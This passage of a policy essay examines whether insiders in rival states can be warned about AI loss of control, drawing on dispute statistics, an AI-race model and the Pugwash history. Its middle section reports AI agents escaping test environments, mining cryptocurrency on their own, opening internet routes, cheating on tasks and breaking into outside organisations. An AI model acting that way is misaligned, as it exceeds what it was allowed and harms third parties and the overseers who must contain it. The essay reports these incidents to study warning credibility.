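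Kim then repeated the comparison of regimes with nearly 850,000 directed dyad-years, using a different classification of dictatorships. The table gives the odds that each type would start a dispute, with democracies set at 1. The middle column of results controls for territorial rivalries, and the last also controls for lasting differences between pairs of countries that the other variables don't capture.

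| Regime type | Can insiders punish the leader? | Basic comparison | With territorial rivalries | With rivalries and differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (civilian) | Yes | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Junta (military) | Yes | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Boss (civilian) | No | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Strongman (military) | No | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

In the basic comparison, juntas are clearly more aggressive than machines. Once Kim controls for territorial rivalries, the difference is no longer statistically significant, and in the last column juntas have the lower figure. Juntas start more disputes than machines over territory but not over other issues, which is what we would expect if their neighbours were the cause. Kim's results also cast some doubt on the claim that machines are as peaceful as democracies, since it holds in the basic comparison but not in the last column.

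The contrast between bosses and machines is much more robust. Bosses have about twice the odds of machines in all three columns. This is the best evidence here for the insider strategy, because it suggests that civilian insiders who can punish a leader make the leader more careful. The difference between strongmen and juntas is smaller in Kim's figures, so there is less reason to expect the same of officers.

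The data have problems, however. Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, compared Weeks's classification with an earlier one by Brian Lai and Dan Slater that uses the same four names for regime types. For the years both cover, Weeks counts 105 leaders of juntas and Lai and Slater count 50, but they agree on only 16. Results that depend on telling juntas apart from other regimes deserve some suspicion.

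Siverson and Johnson also measured how soon new leaders started their first dispute. Leopoldo Galtieri, who took over Argentina's junta in December 1981, invaded the Falkland Islands less than four months later. In general, military leaders were quicker than other leaders to start disputes, and strongmen were the quickest. Leaders of regimes that Lai and Slater classify as juntas were not significantly quicker, and Siverson and Johnson suggest this may be because a junta's members have to discuss a dispute before starting one. If that is right, insiders can slow the leader down even when they are no more cautious than the leader.

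If Kim is right that foreign threats explain why juntas start disputes, a threatening rival may make insiders both more powerful and more willing to take risks. Officers who fear that another country is about to build superintelligence would have great influence, but they would place little value on the status quo.

### From war to AI

Evidence about war may not carry over to AI. Governments have long experience of war, and officers have plans and doctrines for it, but neither group has comparable experience of permanently losing control of an AI system. Many of the disputes in these studies were also minor.

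Officers could be more cautious about AI than about war. The training that makes force seem normal also teaches them to value discipline and a clear chain of command, so a weapon that might stop obeying orders could alarm them more than it would a politician. They could equally well treat it as one more dangerous technology that they know how to manage. Studies of military disputes cannot settle this, and they leave out the scientists, who may judge an AI system differently from both the officers and the leader.

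One reason to expect insiders to be more cautious than the leader about AI applies whatever their profession. A general or a laboratory director would get a smaller share of the gains from dominance than the leader, but would suffer a catastrophe in full. Losing control is therefore worse for insiders relative to the prize, even if they dread it no more than the leader does. If the leader values dominance twice as much as a general does and both fear catastrophe equally, the general's *C* is twice the leader's.

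### Different costs, the same race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how high *C* must be before a country should stop racing. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries, where *C* can be greater than 1. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk for the country that pauses but makes it less likely to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

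The choice also depends on how far ahead one country is, how much better it is to win than to come second, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Let *A* be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *r* the 15 per cent risk. Let *L* be a country's chance of losing if both countries follow the same policy, and let σ measure the technological uncertainty. If the rival pauses, racing stops paying once

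*C* ≥ (*A*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *L* − 1

If the rival races, the cost has to reach a different level before a country should pause alone:

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*) × *A*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally matched countries, with σ at 0.1, the lower of the two values that Roussel and colleagues plot, the limits are about 1.6 if the rival pauses and 8.9 if it races. Below 1.6, each country should race whatever the other does, which they call Preemption. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two limits, each should do what it expects the other to do, which they call Trust. If one country is well ahead, there can also be a fourth case, Subversion, in which the leading country pauses and the other races to catch up.

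The second limit is so much higher because pausing alone makes the world only slightly safer. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the other wins about 82 per cent of the time and still runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the overall chance falls only to about 12 per cent. The pausing country's chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player and the cost *C* as an objective fact that both players know. They say future work could let the players have different beliefs about *C* and include the political games inside each country. The insider strategy depends on both, but their formulas can at least show what each person in a divided government would want.

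Suppose the leader thinks catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good (*C* = 1), while a senior general thinks it would be five times as bad (*C* = 5). The leader wants to race whether or not the rival does. The general wants to pause if the rival pauses, but to race if the rival races. Only an insider who put *C* above 8.9 would want their country to stop first. Insiders can therefore be much more frightened than the leader and still support racing when the rival races.

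Insiders are easier to persuade in a country that is ahead. If a country has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy, its insiders need to put *C* only slightly above zero to favour pausing alongside the rival, and at about 3 to favour pausing alone. For insiders in the country that is behind, the figures are about 3.1 and 14.8. A warning that might convince officials in the leading country could therefore fail with equally cautious officials in the other.

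Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence also encourage restraint. If σ doubles to 0.2, the limits for equally matched countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. An outsider who tells foreign generals that superintelligence is close, so that they will take the danger seriously, may make them keener to race. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a similar problem. If superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat other great powers, losing control of it also threatens the survival of the country that built it. An insider who comes to believe in that power has both more to fear and more to gain from the project. Since *C* measures how bad catastrophe would be relative to victory, it rises only if the insider's fear of catastrophe grows faster than their hope of victory.

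Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They point to warnings by prominent researchers, the international AI safety summits and opinion polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This is decent evidence about researchers and the American public, but little evidence about generals or party officials. Politicians can also sign a declaration about catastrophic risks without believing the cost is anywhere near 8.9.

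For insiders whose estimate is between the two limits, information about the rival's plans matters as much as information about the danger. The general whose estimate is 5 already has reason to want a pause, but will not ask for one without some evidence that the rival is pausing too.

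## When insiders can believe a rival's warning about AI

Suppose an American scientist tells a Chinese general that an advanced AI system could escape human control. If the general believes this and argues for a slower programme, the United States gains a competitive advantage whether or not the danger is real. The general therefore learns little from the warning. An American general would have the same reason to discount a warning from Beijing.

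### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing and commits to nothing by sending it, and the receiver can't check it. It can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk carries less information the further apart the two sides' interests are. Rivals in AI both want to avoid a catastrophe, but each also wants the other to slow down, so a warning that is only cheap talk carries only a little information.

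A costly signal is an action that the sender would be much less likely to take if its claim were false. A country that stops its own most dangerous AI project loses time in the race. It might accept that loss if it thought the project could kill everyone, but it would rarely do so just to make a trick more convincing. Expense alone does not make a warning credible. A publicity campaign about AI risk costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and a government that only wanted to slow its rival might pay for one.

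### How far a warning should move an insider

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is high and a 90 per cent chance that it is low. The official expects the rival to issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger is high, and 60 per cent of the time if it is low. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high danger after a warning is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent

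Now suppose that the rival also pauses its own work, and that it would warn and pause 90 per cent of the time if the danger is high but only 10 per cent of the time if it is low. The probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

The warning alone is one and a half times as likely when the danger is high as when it is low. The warning with a pause is nine times as likely, so it raises the official's estimate of the danger much more.

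Whether this changes the official's mind about the project depends on how dangerous "high" and "low" are. Suppose high danger means a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and low danger means 2 per cent. The official's overall estimate then starts at about 6 per cent and rises to 7 per cent after the warning and 21 per cent after the pause. In the earlier example of a leader close to losing power and an insider with a secure career, the insider opposed the project if the risk was above 15 per cent, and the leader opposed it only if the risk was above 40 per cent. The warning alone would leave both in favour. The pause would turn the insider against the project but not the leader, as the insider strategy requires.

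Assuming that a frightened rival would nearly always pause is optimistic. Suppose instead that it warns as often as before, but both warns and pauses only 45 per cent of the time if the danger is high and 5 per cent if it is low. A warning with a pause still raises the official's belief that the danger is high from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. A warning without a pause now lowers it to about 8 per cent, because the official takes the missing pause as a sign that the rival isn't afraid.

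Three independent warnings, each as informative as the first, would raise the official's belief to 27 per cent. But if all three senders would benefit from the same slowdown, the official has reason to count their warnings as little more than one.

### Evidence the insider can check

Insiders don't need to trust a rival if they can test the claim themselves. This is easier with models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a test environment. The model did not try to attack other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), but Frontier's chief executive said it lacked guardrails.

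A Chinese official who wanted to dismiss this soon had a respectable reason to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose test software Frontier had used, called the firm's account inaccurate and irresponsible and blamed the way Frontier had set up the test. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. In China, the newspaper 每日经济新闻 covered the dispute in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案* (2026), with a headline question about whether the model was out of control or the test was faulty.

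Both the model and the test software are public, so a Chinese laboratory can repeat the test and decide for itself. It can't do this with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private. This limits what American scientists can prove to Chinese colleagues about the systems that worry them most.

Chinese officials also have evidence from Moonshot, which had little reason to invent faults in its own product. As 每日经济新闻 noted, Moonshot's Kimi team published a technical report 11 days before Frontier's announcement. In it, the team wrote that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat on their tasks, and that unexpected actions by agents had repeatedly crashed its systems in early experiments.

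An incident that insiders discover in their own systems is even more persuasive. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an AI agent called ROME, during which Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. It had also opened a route from its closed environment to the internet, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), which describes the team as Alibaba-backed. Because the alarm came from Chinese security equipment and Chinese engineers investigated it, a Chinese general who doubts the story can send someone to talk to the engineers.

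But these incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. An official who accepts every detail may conclude that laboratories need better test environments, and that engineers will fix this problem as they have fixed others. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car, useful and ultimately manageable through regulation. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents will exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

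### Warnings that cost the sender something

A company is more believable when it reports its own failures than when it reports a competitor's. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three other organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three told Anthropic that they had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept at least part of this quiet.

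The disclosures caused trouble for OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members of the US House of Representatives demanded explanations from OpenAI, 22 wrote to Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the companies to pause work on new models. Chinese readers could learn all of this from 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily).

Insiders could also compare accounts from people with different interests. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the same day in August. Hugging Face did its own investigation and found a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, more useful for the work than the more tightly restricted American models. All of this would be difficult to explain as an American plot to frighten China.

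A sceptic could reply that the companies also had something to gain. Candour is good for a laboratory's reputation, and stricter safety rules may hurt smaller competitors more. Reporting that an AI system broke into other companies also advertises its abilities. So the admissions are strong evidence that the incidents happened, but weaker evidence that the companies' preferred policies are free of self-interest.

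Restraint by the sender is the most persuasive signal and the hardest to obtain. James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Governments can sink costs by accepting a loss now, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer one later if they break their word. A pause in training sinks costs because nobody can recover the lost months. A government ties its hands if it passes a law against a dangerous method or admits foreign inspectors, who would expose any cheating.

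A rival's restraint makes its warning more credible only if insiders can see it. Even if the rival announces a pause in one laboratory, they may suspect that it hides faster work in another. A leading country's warning is also more credible if it pauses without requiring others to do the same, because it gives up part of its lead. If it will pause only when everyone else does, it may be trying to preserve that lead.

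### Beijing's reaction in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading AI laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it. The essay also urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying the abilities of American models.

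Two days later, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China on the pace of AI while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

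Xiang has a point. Someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI could have written that essay, but so could someone who only wanted to keep the United States ahead. Amodei may believe in both the danger and the chip controls, but a Chinese official could not tell from the essay alone which motive lay behind it.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a longer attack published four days after the first reactions, argued that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act that way. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned a share offering that could raise $100 billion, and that the company had recently agreed to buy enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the month. The article is propaganda, but it applied the test for a costly signal, and the American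 companies failed it. An AI governance centre at Fudan University has also examined the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's earlier policy proposals.

Stan points out that Amodei's essay appeared on a personal blog, but the ministry responded as if it set out the American government's position. It plainly didn't, since Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day as the Chinese reactions and said he wanted to keep the American lead. His refusal makes it less likely that the essay was a government trick, but it also gave Chinese insiders reason not to expect an American pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, many frightened insiders would support a pause only if the rival paused too, so Chinese insiders could believe Amodei and still have reason to keep racing.

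Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own essay on the dangers of AI on 13 September. Chen's ministry is responsible for both espionage and catching foreign spies. The risks he lists appear in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site:

1. threats to political security, such as rumours spread with AI-generated images and video;
2. more powerful cyberattacks;
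3. espionage and leaks of sensitive data;
4. technological monopolies, by which he means foreign restrictions on chips and other technology;
5. disruption of government and social order;
6. changes in warfare.

Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattacks are becoming cheaper and more automated, which he says seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure. He is more worried about a hostile country using these models than about the models acting on their own.

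Chen also describes AI as a new arena of rivalry between major powers and calls for a national effort to advance it, with security as a minimum requirement (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. Rao (2026) observed in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the government was warning of serious risks from AI while refusing to slow down.

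Beijing did not deny that people could lose control of AI. Chinese regulators had included the possibility in their safety framework two years earlier, and even the Global Times editorial claimed that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control. Chinese officials and journalists mainly disputed the Americans' motives and the proposed remedy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears others will use "security" to restrict its technological development, but he also thought the two countries were coming to a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

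Incidents seem to have done more than appeals to bring this about. Tse told AFP that prominent incidents had acted as "warning shots" and pushed AI up Beijing's list of priorities. He also credited jumps in AI capabilities and the automation of AI development, so it is hard to say how much the incidents contributed.

State media don't reliably show what insiders privately believe, since a Chinese official could hardly have agreed in public with an American executive who wanted to deny China chips. The episode still suggests that senders should keep warnings about losing control of AI separate from demands that would weaken the recipient. If they think they must make those demands, they should expect the warning to persuade fewer people.

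### When a warning makes the prize look larger

People who warn about advanced AI usually have to explain how powerful it could become. Some listeners will remember the power better than the danger. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher quoted by Stan, said that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that sees its laboratories this way will want to protect and expand them.

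Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, is the kind of insider a foreign warning would have to convince. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to have the risks that American developers were discussing, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He also acknowledged a need for balance (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

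Insiders had some reason to think that Chinese models were behind. In a joint evaluation by British and American government testers in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of offensive cyber skills, against 76 per cent for the leading American models. An insider could conclude that containment failures were still an American problem. However, ROME was far less capable than the American models and still exceeded its instructions. Thorbecke notes that Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". His warning is harder for a Chinese official to dismiss than one from Amodei.

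The earlier formula for when a risk-neutral person would gamble shows how a believable warning can backfire. The secure insider valued the status quo at 0.7 and so would accept a risk of up to 15 per cent. Suppose a warning raises the insider's estimate of the risk from 6 to 21 per cent, which is enough to turn them against the project. If the same warning also convinces them that the rival will soon have an overwhelming weapon, they may value the status quo at only 0.4. They would then accept a risk of up to 30 per cent and still support the project.

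Warnings are less likely to have this effect if they show that AI is hard to control without making it look like a decisive weapon. For example, an agent that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its developer's servers is disobedient but has no military use. Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so those incidents are also stronger evidence of poor control than of extraordinary power. A demonstration that a model can disable a power grid would get more attention from generals, but some of them would then ask for such a model.

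### Open and covert appeals

Outsiders can publish a warning, which the leader will also hear, or deliver it secretly to selected insiders.

Experts can challenge a public warning, and insiders can put more trust in one that survives their criticism. Insiders can also discuss it with colleagues without explaining how they learned of it. They know their colleagues have heard it too, which matters if they are to object together, because nobody wants to be the only one to raise the subject. A leader who can read the warning also has less reason to suspect a conspiracy, and that suspicion could make the leader keener to gamble.

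The CIA has approached Chinese officials very differently, using public videos to seek secret relationships that would give it information from China. In May 2025 it released two videos in Mandarin that encouraged officials to contact it secretly. One follows a fictional Communist Party official who fears for their family after watching the party discard more senior colleagues. A later video addressed military officers.

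The videos target many of the people the insider strategy would try to warn. An official who knows that an American agency wants to recruit them will reasonably wonder whether an American scientist with an urgent message about AI is part of the same effort. Chinese security officials encourage this suspicion. In earlier statements translated by Cowhig, Chen's ministry warned Chinese experts about traps set for them abroad and approaches from foreign intelligence agencies.

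A secret approach can get the recipient killed. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. A scientist who secretly meets a foreigner to talk only about AI safety has no good way to prove afterwards that they discussed nothing else. If the authorities discover the meeting, they may also restrict travel and correspondence for scientists who had nothing to do with it. Even one covert operation disguised as a safety discussion could discredit many honest discussions.

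Secret warnings still have advantages. A leader can censor an open warning or have state media denounce it, and insiders who then repeat it risk their careers. Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how a model escaped, which could help somebody repeat the attack. People also admit mistakes more readily in private. If a leader has silenced every open critic and is about to start a reckless project, a secret message may be the only warning that reaches insiders.

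The case for a covert appeal is strongest in that last situation, but the recipient also has the least reason to believe it then. They can't ask colleagues to check the evidence without revealing the contact, and the message could be a trap set by their own security service. Even if they believe the message, they don't know who else has received it, so they would probably have to act alone.

Private contact keeps most of its benefits even when the recipient's government knows about it. Laboratories can exchange sensitive test results confidentially at a meeting both governments have approved. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it contacted the organisations its models had broken into but did not name them publicly. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences also talked privately while their governments knew they were meeting. The leader may send observers to such a meeting or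 forbid it, but scientists who attend can report what they learned without first having to explain why they were there.

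## Scientists as a channel: Pugwash and Soviet arms control

Scientists tried something close to the insider strategy during the Cold War. From 1957, Western scientists at the Pugwash conferences tried to convince Soviet colleagues, some of whom could speak to Soviet leaders, that certain nuclear weapons policies endangered both sides. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded from Russian archives and interviews that groups like Pugwash sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet policy.

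American scientists clearly changed the mind of at least one leading Soviet scientist about missile defence. It is harder to show that Soviet scientists then changed their leaders' minds, and the best-known successes came under leaders who already had reasons to agree.

### What Pugwash was

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that urged scientists to meet and discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met on the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the organisers invited them as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The scientists talked in private and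 published a statement afterwards. By 1962 the conference had grown to 175 people.

Track II diplomacy means unofficial policy talks between people from rival states. Track I means official negotiations, and Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that officials also attend. People at a Track II meeting can explore an idea that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to commit a government, and can then take it to someone with power at home.

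The founders of Pugwash wanted to influence governments, help scientists talk to one another and educate the public. These aims soon conflicted. In a 1959 letter that Sachse quotes, one of the organisers, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, argued that scientists could rouse the public without worrying about their respectability, but needed the trust of the "establishments" to carry messages between governments. Eaton, who had paid for the first meetings, made that trust harder to win by speaking up for Khrushchev. The organisers broke with him, but the American senator Thomas Dodd still denounced the conferences as "communist conclaves".

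### How Soviet authorities used and watched their delegation

The Communist Party's leadership approved all four Soviet delegates to the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Three were scientists from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led by the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020) shows from the Soviet group's papers that the Academy told delegates before most conferences to promote the party line. The instructions for the second conference, in 1958, were twelve pages long.

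Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, saw the scientists' opposition to nuclear tests as an opportunity for propaganda. In August 1957 the Central Committee ordered a large conference in Moscow and a press campaign about Pugwash. Within five weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing the government's latest proposal on nuclear tests, and more than 2,000 had gathered in Moscow to hear that scientists and the government agreed.

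Scientists also passed ideas up to the Soviet leadership. At the 1958 conference the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks about disarmament. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev, with support from the Soviet atomic programme's scientific head and its minister. The party leadership approved it that June, but the first meeting did not take place until 1960.

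Topchiev could also decide how to present what he passed on. In October 1959 he sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended a "balance of terror", with a covering letter saying that Szilard wanted a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against publishing the paper, because Soviet editors would have to attack it and that would damage relations with Szilard. A leader may therefore first hear a foreign warning from someone careful to distance themselves from it.

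The delegates had little choice about this. Lüscher shows that they kept their place at the conferences by assuring the party that they had defended Soviet policy and assuring Western colleagues that they had influence in Moscow. When Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at the third conference, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. By his own account, Topchiev persuaded them that it showed how much influence Soviet scientists had.

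The physicist Andrei Sakharov, by then a persecuted dissident, took a harsher view of the Soviet delegates. In a 1982 letter that *Two Letters to the Pugwash* examines, he called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". Both views were probably partly right, since the delegates with the best access were also the ones the party trusted most.

American scientists were not entirely independent either. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times, American delegates stayed in close touch with the White House, partly because this made Soviet scientists take them more seriously.

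### The case against missile defences

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists came to think that ABMs would make nuclear war more likely and speed up the arms race, even though they look harmless because they only protect people.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's warheads. The victim could still fire 200 back, and fear of those 200 deters the attack. Now suppose each country builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. In a full attack, 800 warheads would still get through, but the defence would stop all 200 that survived a surprise attack. In a crisis, each country would then have a reason to strike first, because it could block the retaliation but would risk ruin if it waited.

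Each country could restore deterrence by building more warheads. If the other side's defence could stop 200 warheads, a country that wanted 200 to get through after a surprise attack would need 400 to survive the attack, and therefore 2,000 to begin with. The defence would have led it to build 1,000 more warheads.

The Soviet Union began to install interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963, and eventually built 64. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

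This was a promising subject for a warning between rivals. The Americans were asking both countries to accept the same limits. Their argument held equally well from either side, and a Soviet scientist could check the calculations by hand.

### From the conferences to the Kremlin

Soviet scientists did not accept the argument at first, and in January 1964 the head of their delegation was still deeply sceptical. Soviet military planners at the time wanted to be able to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, so they had less reason to worry about a weapon that gave an advantage to whichever side struck first.

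The head of the delegation became more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who knew him before and after the change credited those meetings. Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences, including in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which grew out of the 1960 bilateral meeting. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet physicist, co-chaired the group.

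Soviet scientists could also have found the argument in American journals, but those articles mostly explained why missile defences were bad for the United States. In person, an American could explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union too, listen to objections and try again a few months later. After several years of these meetings, the Soviet scientists had some basis for judging whether the Americans were sincere.

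Evangelista also found Soviet citizens who turned against missile defences without going to Pugwash, by reasoning on their own and reading American publications. He describes them as unusually independent-minded. Without Pugwash, others might have come to the same view eventually, but probably more slowly.

The scientists then had to reach the leadership. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, and a small group around him decided whether to negotiate about missile defences. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal or professional connections to members of this group, and so did some of the senior scientists they reported to. Very few documents record what the scientists told these leaders, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Soviet policymaking was so secretive that the lack of records proves little about whether the scientists influenced the decision.

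Close Soviet surveillance of the scientists may have made it more likely that somebody powerful would hear what the Americans had said. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it, and their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December, and a KGB officer in the delegation could also have reported on the discussions to the top leadership.

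The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile launch site, until a 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one area. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

| Step | Main evidence | How firm it is |
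|---|---|---|
| American scientists came to see missile defences as dangerous | Their own writings and talks | Documented |
| They persuaded Soviet scientists | Accounts of the delegation head's change of mind in 1964 | Documented for one leading scientist, inferred for most others |
| Soviet scientists had access to the leadership | Personal and institutional connections | Documented |
| They used it to argue against missile defences | Very few records of direct appeals | Mostly inferred |
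| Leaders agreed to the treaty because of this advice | Soviet statements that used the scientists' reasoning | Inferred, with several rival explanations |

Some participants describe the whole chain with more confidence. Von Hippel says that American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who convinced their leadership. In a September 1972 report quoted in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties, including the ABM Treaty. He was trying to persuade the Soviet government to continue supporting Pugwash, so he had good reason to give it generous credit.

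### Whether the scientists made the difference

Evangelista's case that scientists influenced Soviet leaders rests on timing, access and the lack of a better explanation. The leaders came to understand the argument against missile defences in the same years that scientists with access to those leaders were making it. Soviet officials then used that reasoning in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista considers other reasons the leaders may have had for accepting limits and finds none decisive.

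One of those reasons is that the defences did not work well. If Soviet leaders had stopped believing in the technology by the time negotiations began, they gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a ban. It is unclear from the surviving evidence whether they had. Evangelista thinks there was still a good deal of misplaced optimism.

Brezhnev and his prime minister also wanted an arms control agreement with the United States, and missile defence was one subject on which they could get one. This would explain why they were willing to negotiate, but it does not fully explain why they gave up the right to build a national defence if they still thought it might work.

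Another possibility is that Soviet leaders learned the argument from American officials, who made it before and during the negotiations. They had more reason to suspect a trick when the argument came from an American official than when it came from a Soviet academician. But they could have repeated it without believing it, simply to show that they were ready for a deal.

A later case study, which relies heavily on Evangelista's evidence, finds two accounts about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers had all become pessimistic about missile defences, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists said about stability. In the second, the leaders still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' concerns were crucial in persuading them to give it up.

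That is a respectable result for a few dozen scientists, but the case is not typical. Researchers study it because Pugwash is famous and the treaty succeeded, so it shows what Track II talks can achieve at their best more than what they usually achieve. Even in this case, the American scientists brought the argument to the talks, rather than developing it there, and spent years persuading others to accept it.

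The treaty's direct effects were also modest. Neither country had plans in 1972 to build a defence against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet arsenal continued to grow rapidly afterwards. The treaty did more for relations between the two governments, because it was part of their first bilateral arms control agreement and made later ones easier to negotiate. For the insider strategy, this means the best-documented success of scientific persuasion involved a weapon the leaders may not have wanted very much.

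### The paradox of state strength

Evangelista argues that a few scientists could matter so much in the Soviet dictatorship because the state was so centralised. Outsiders had very few ways to influence the leadership, since the party chose which scientists could travel, told them what to say and controlled the press. But an idea that reached the leader could quickly become policy, because he did not have to win over an independent parliament or a hostile electorate.

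Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that the pattern reversed when the Soviet system began to open up after 1989. Campaigners for disarmament could promote their policies more freely but had less success getting the state to adopt them.

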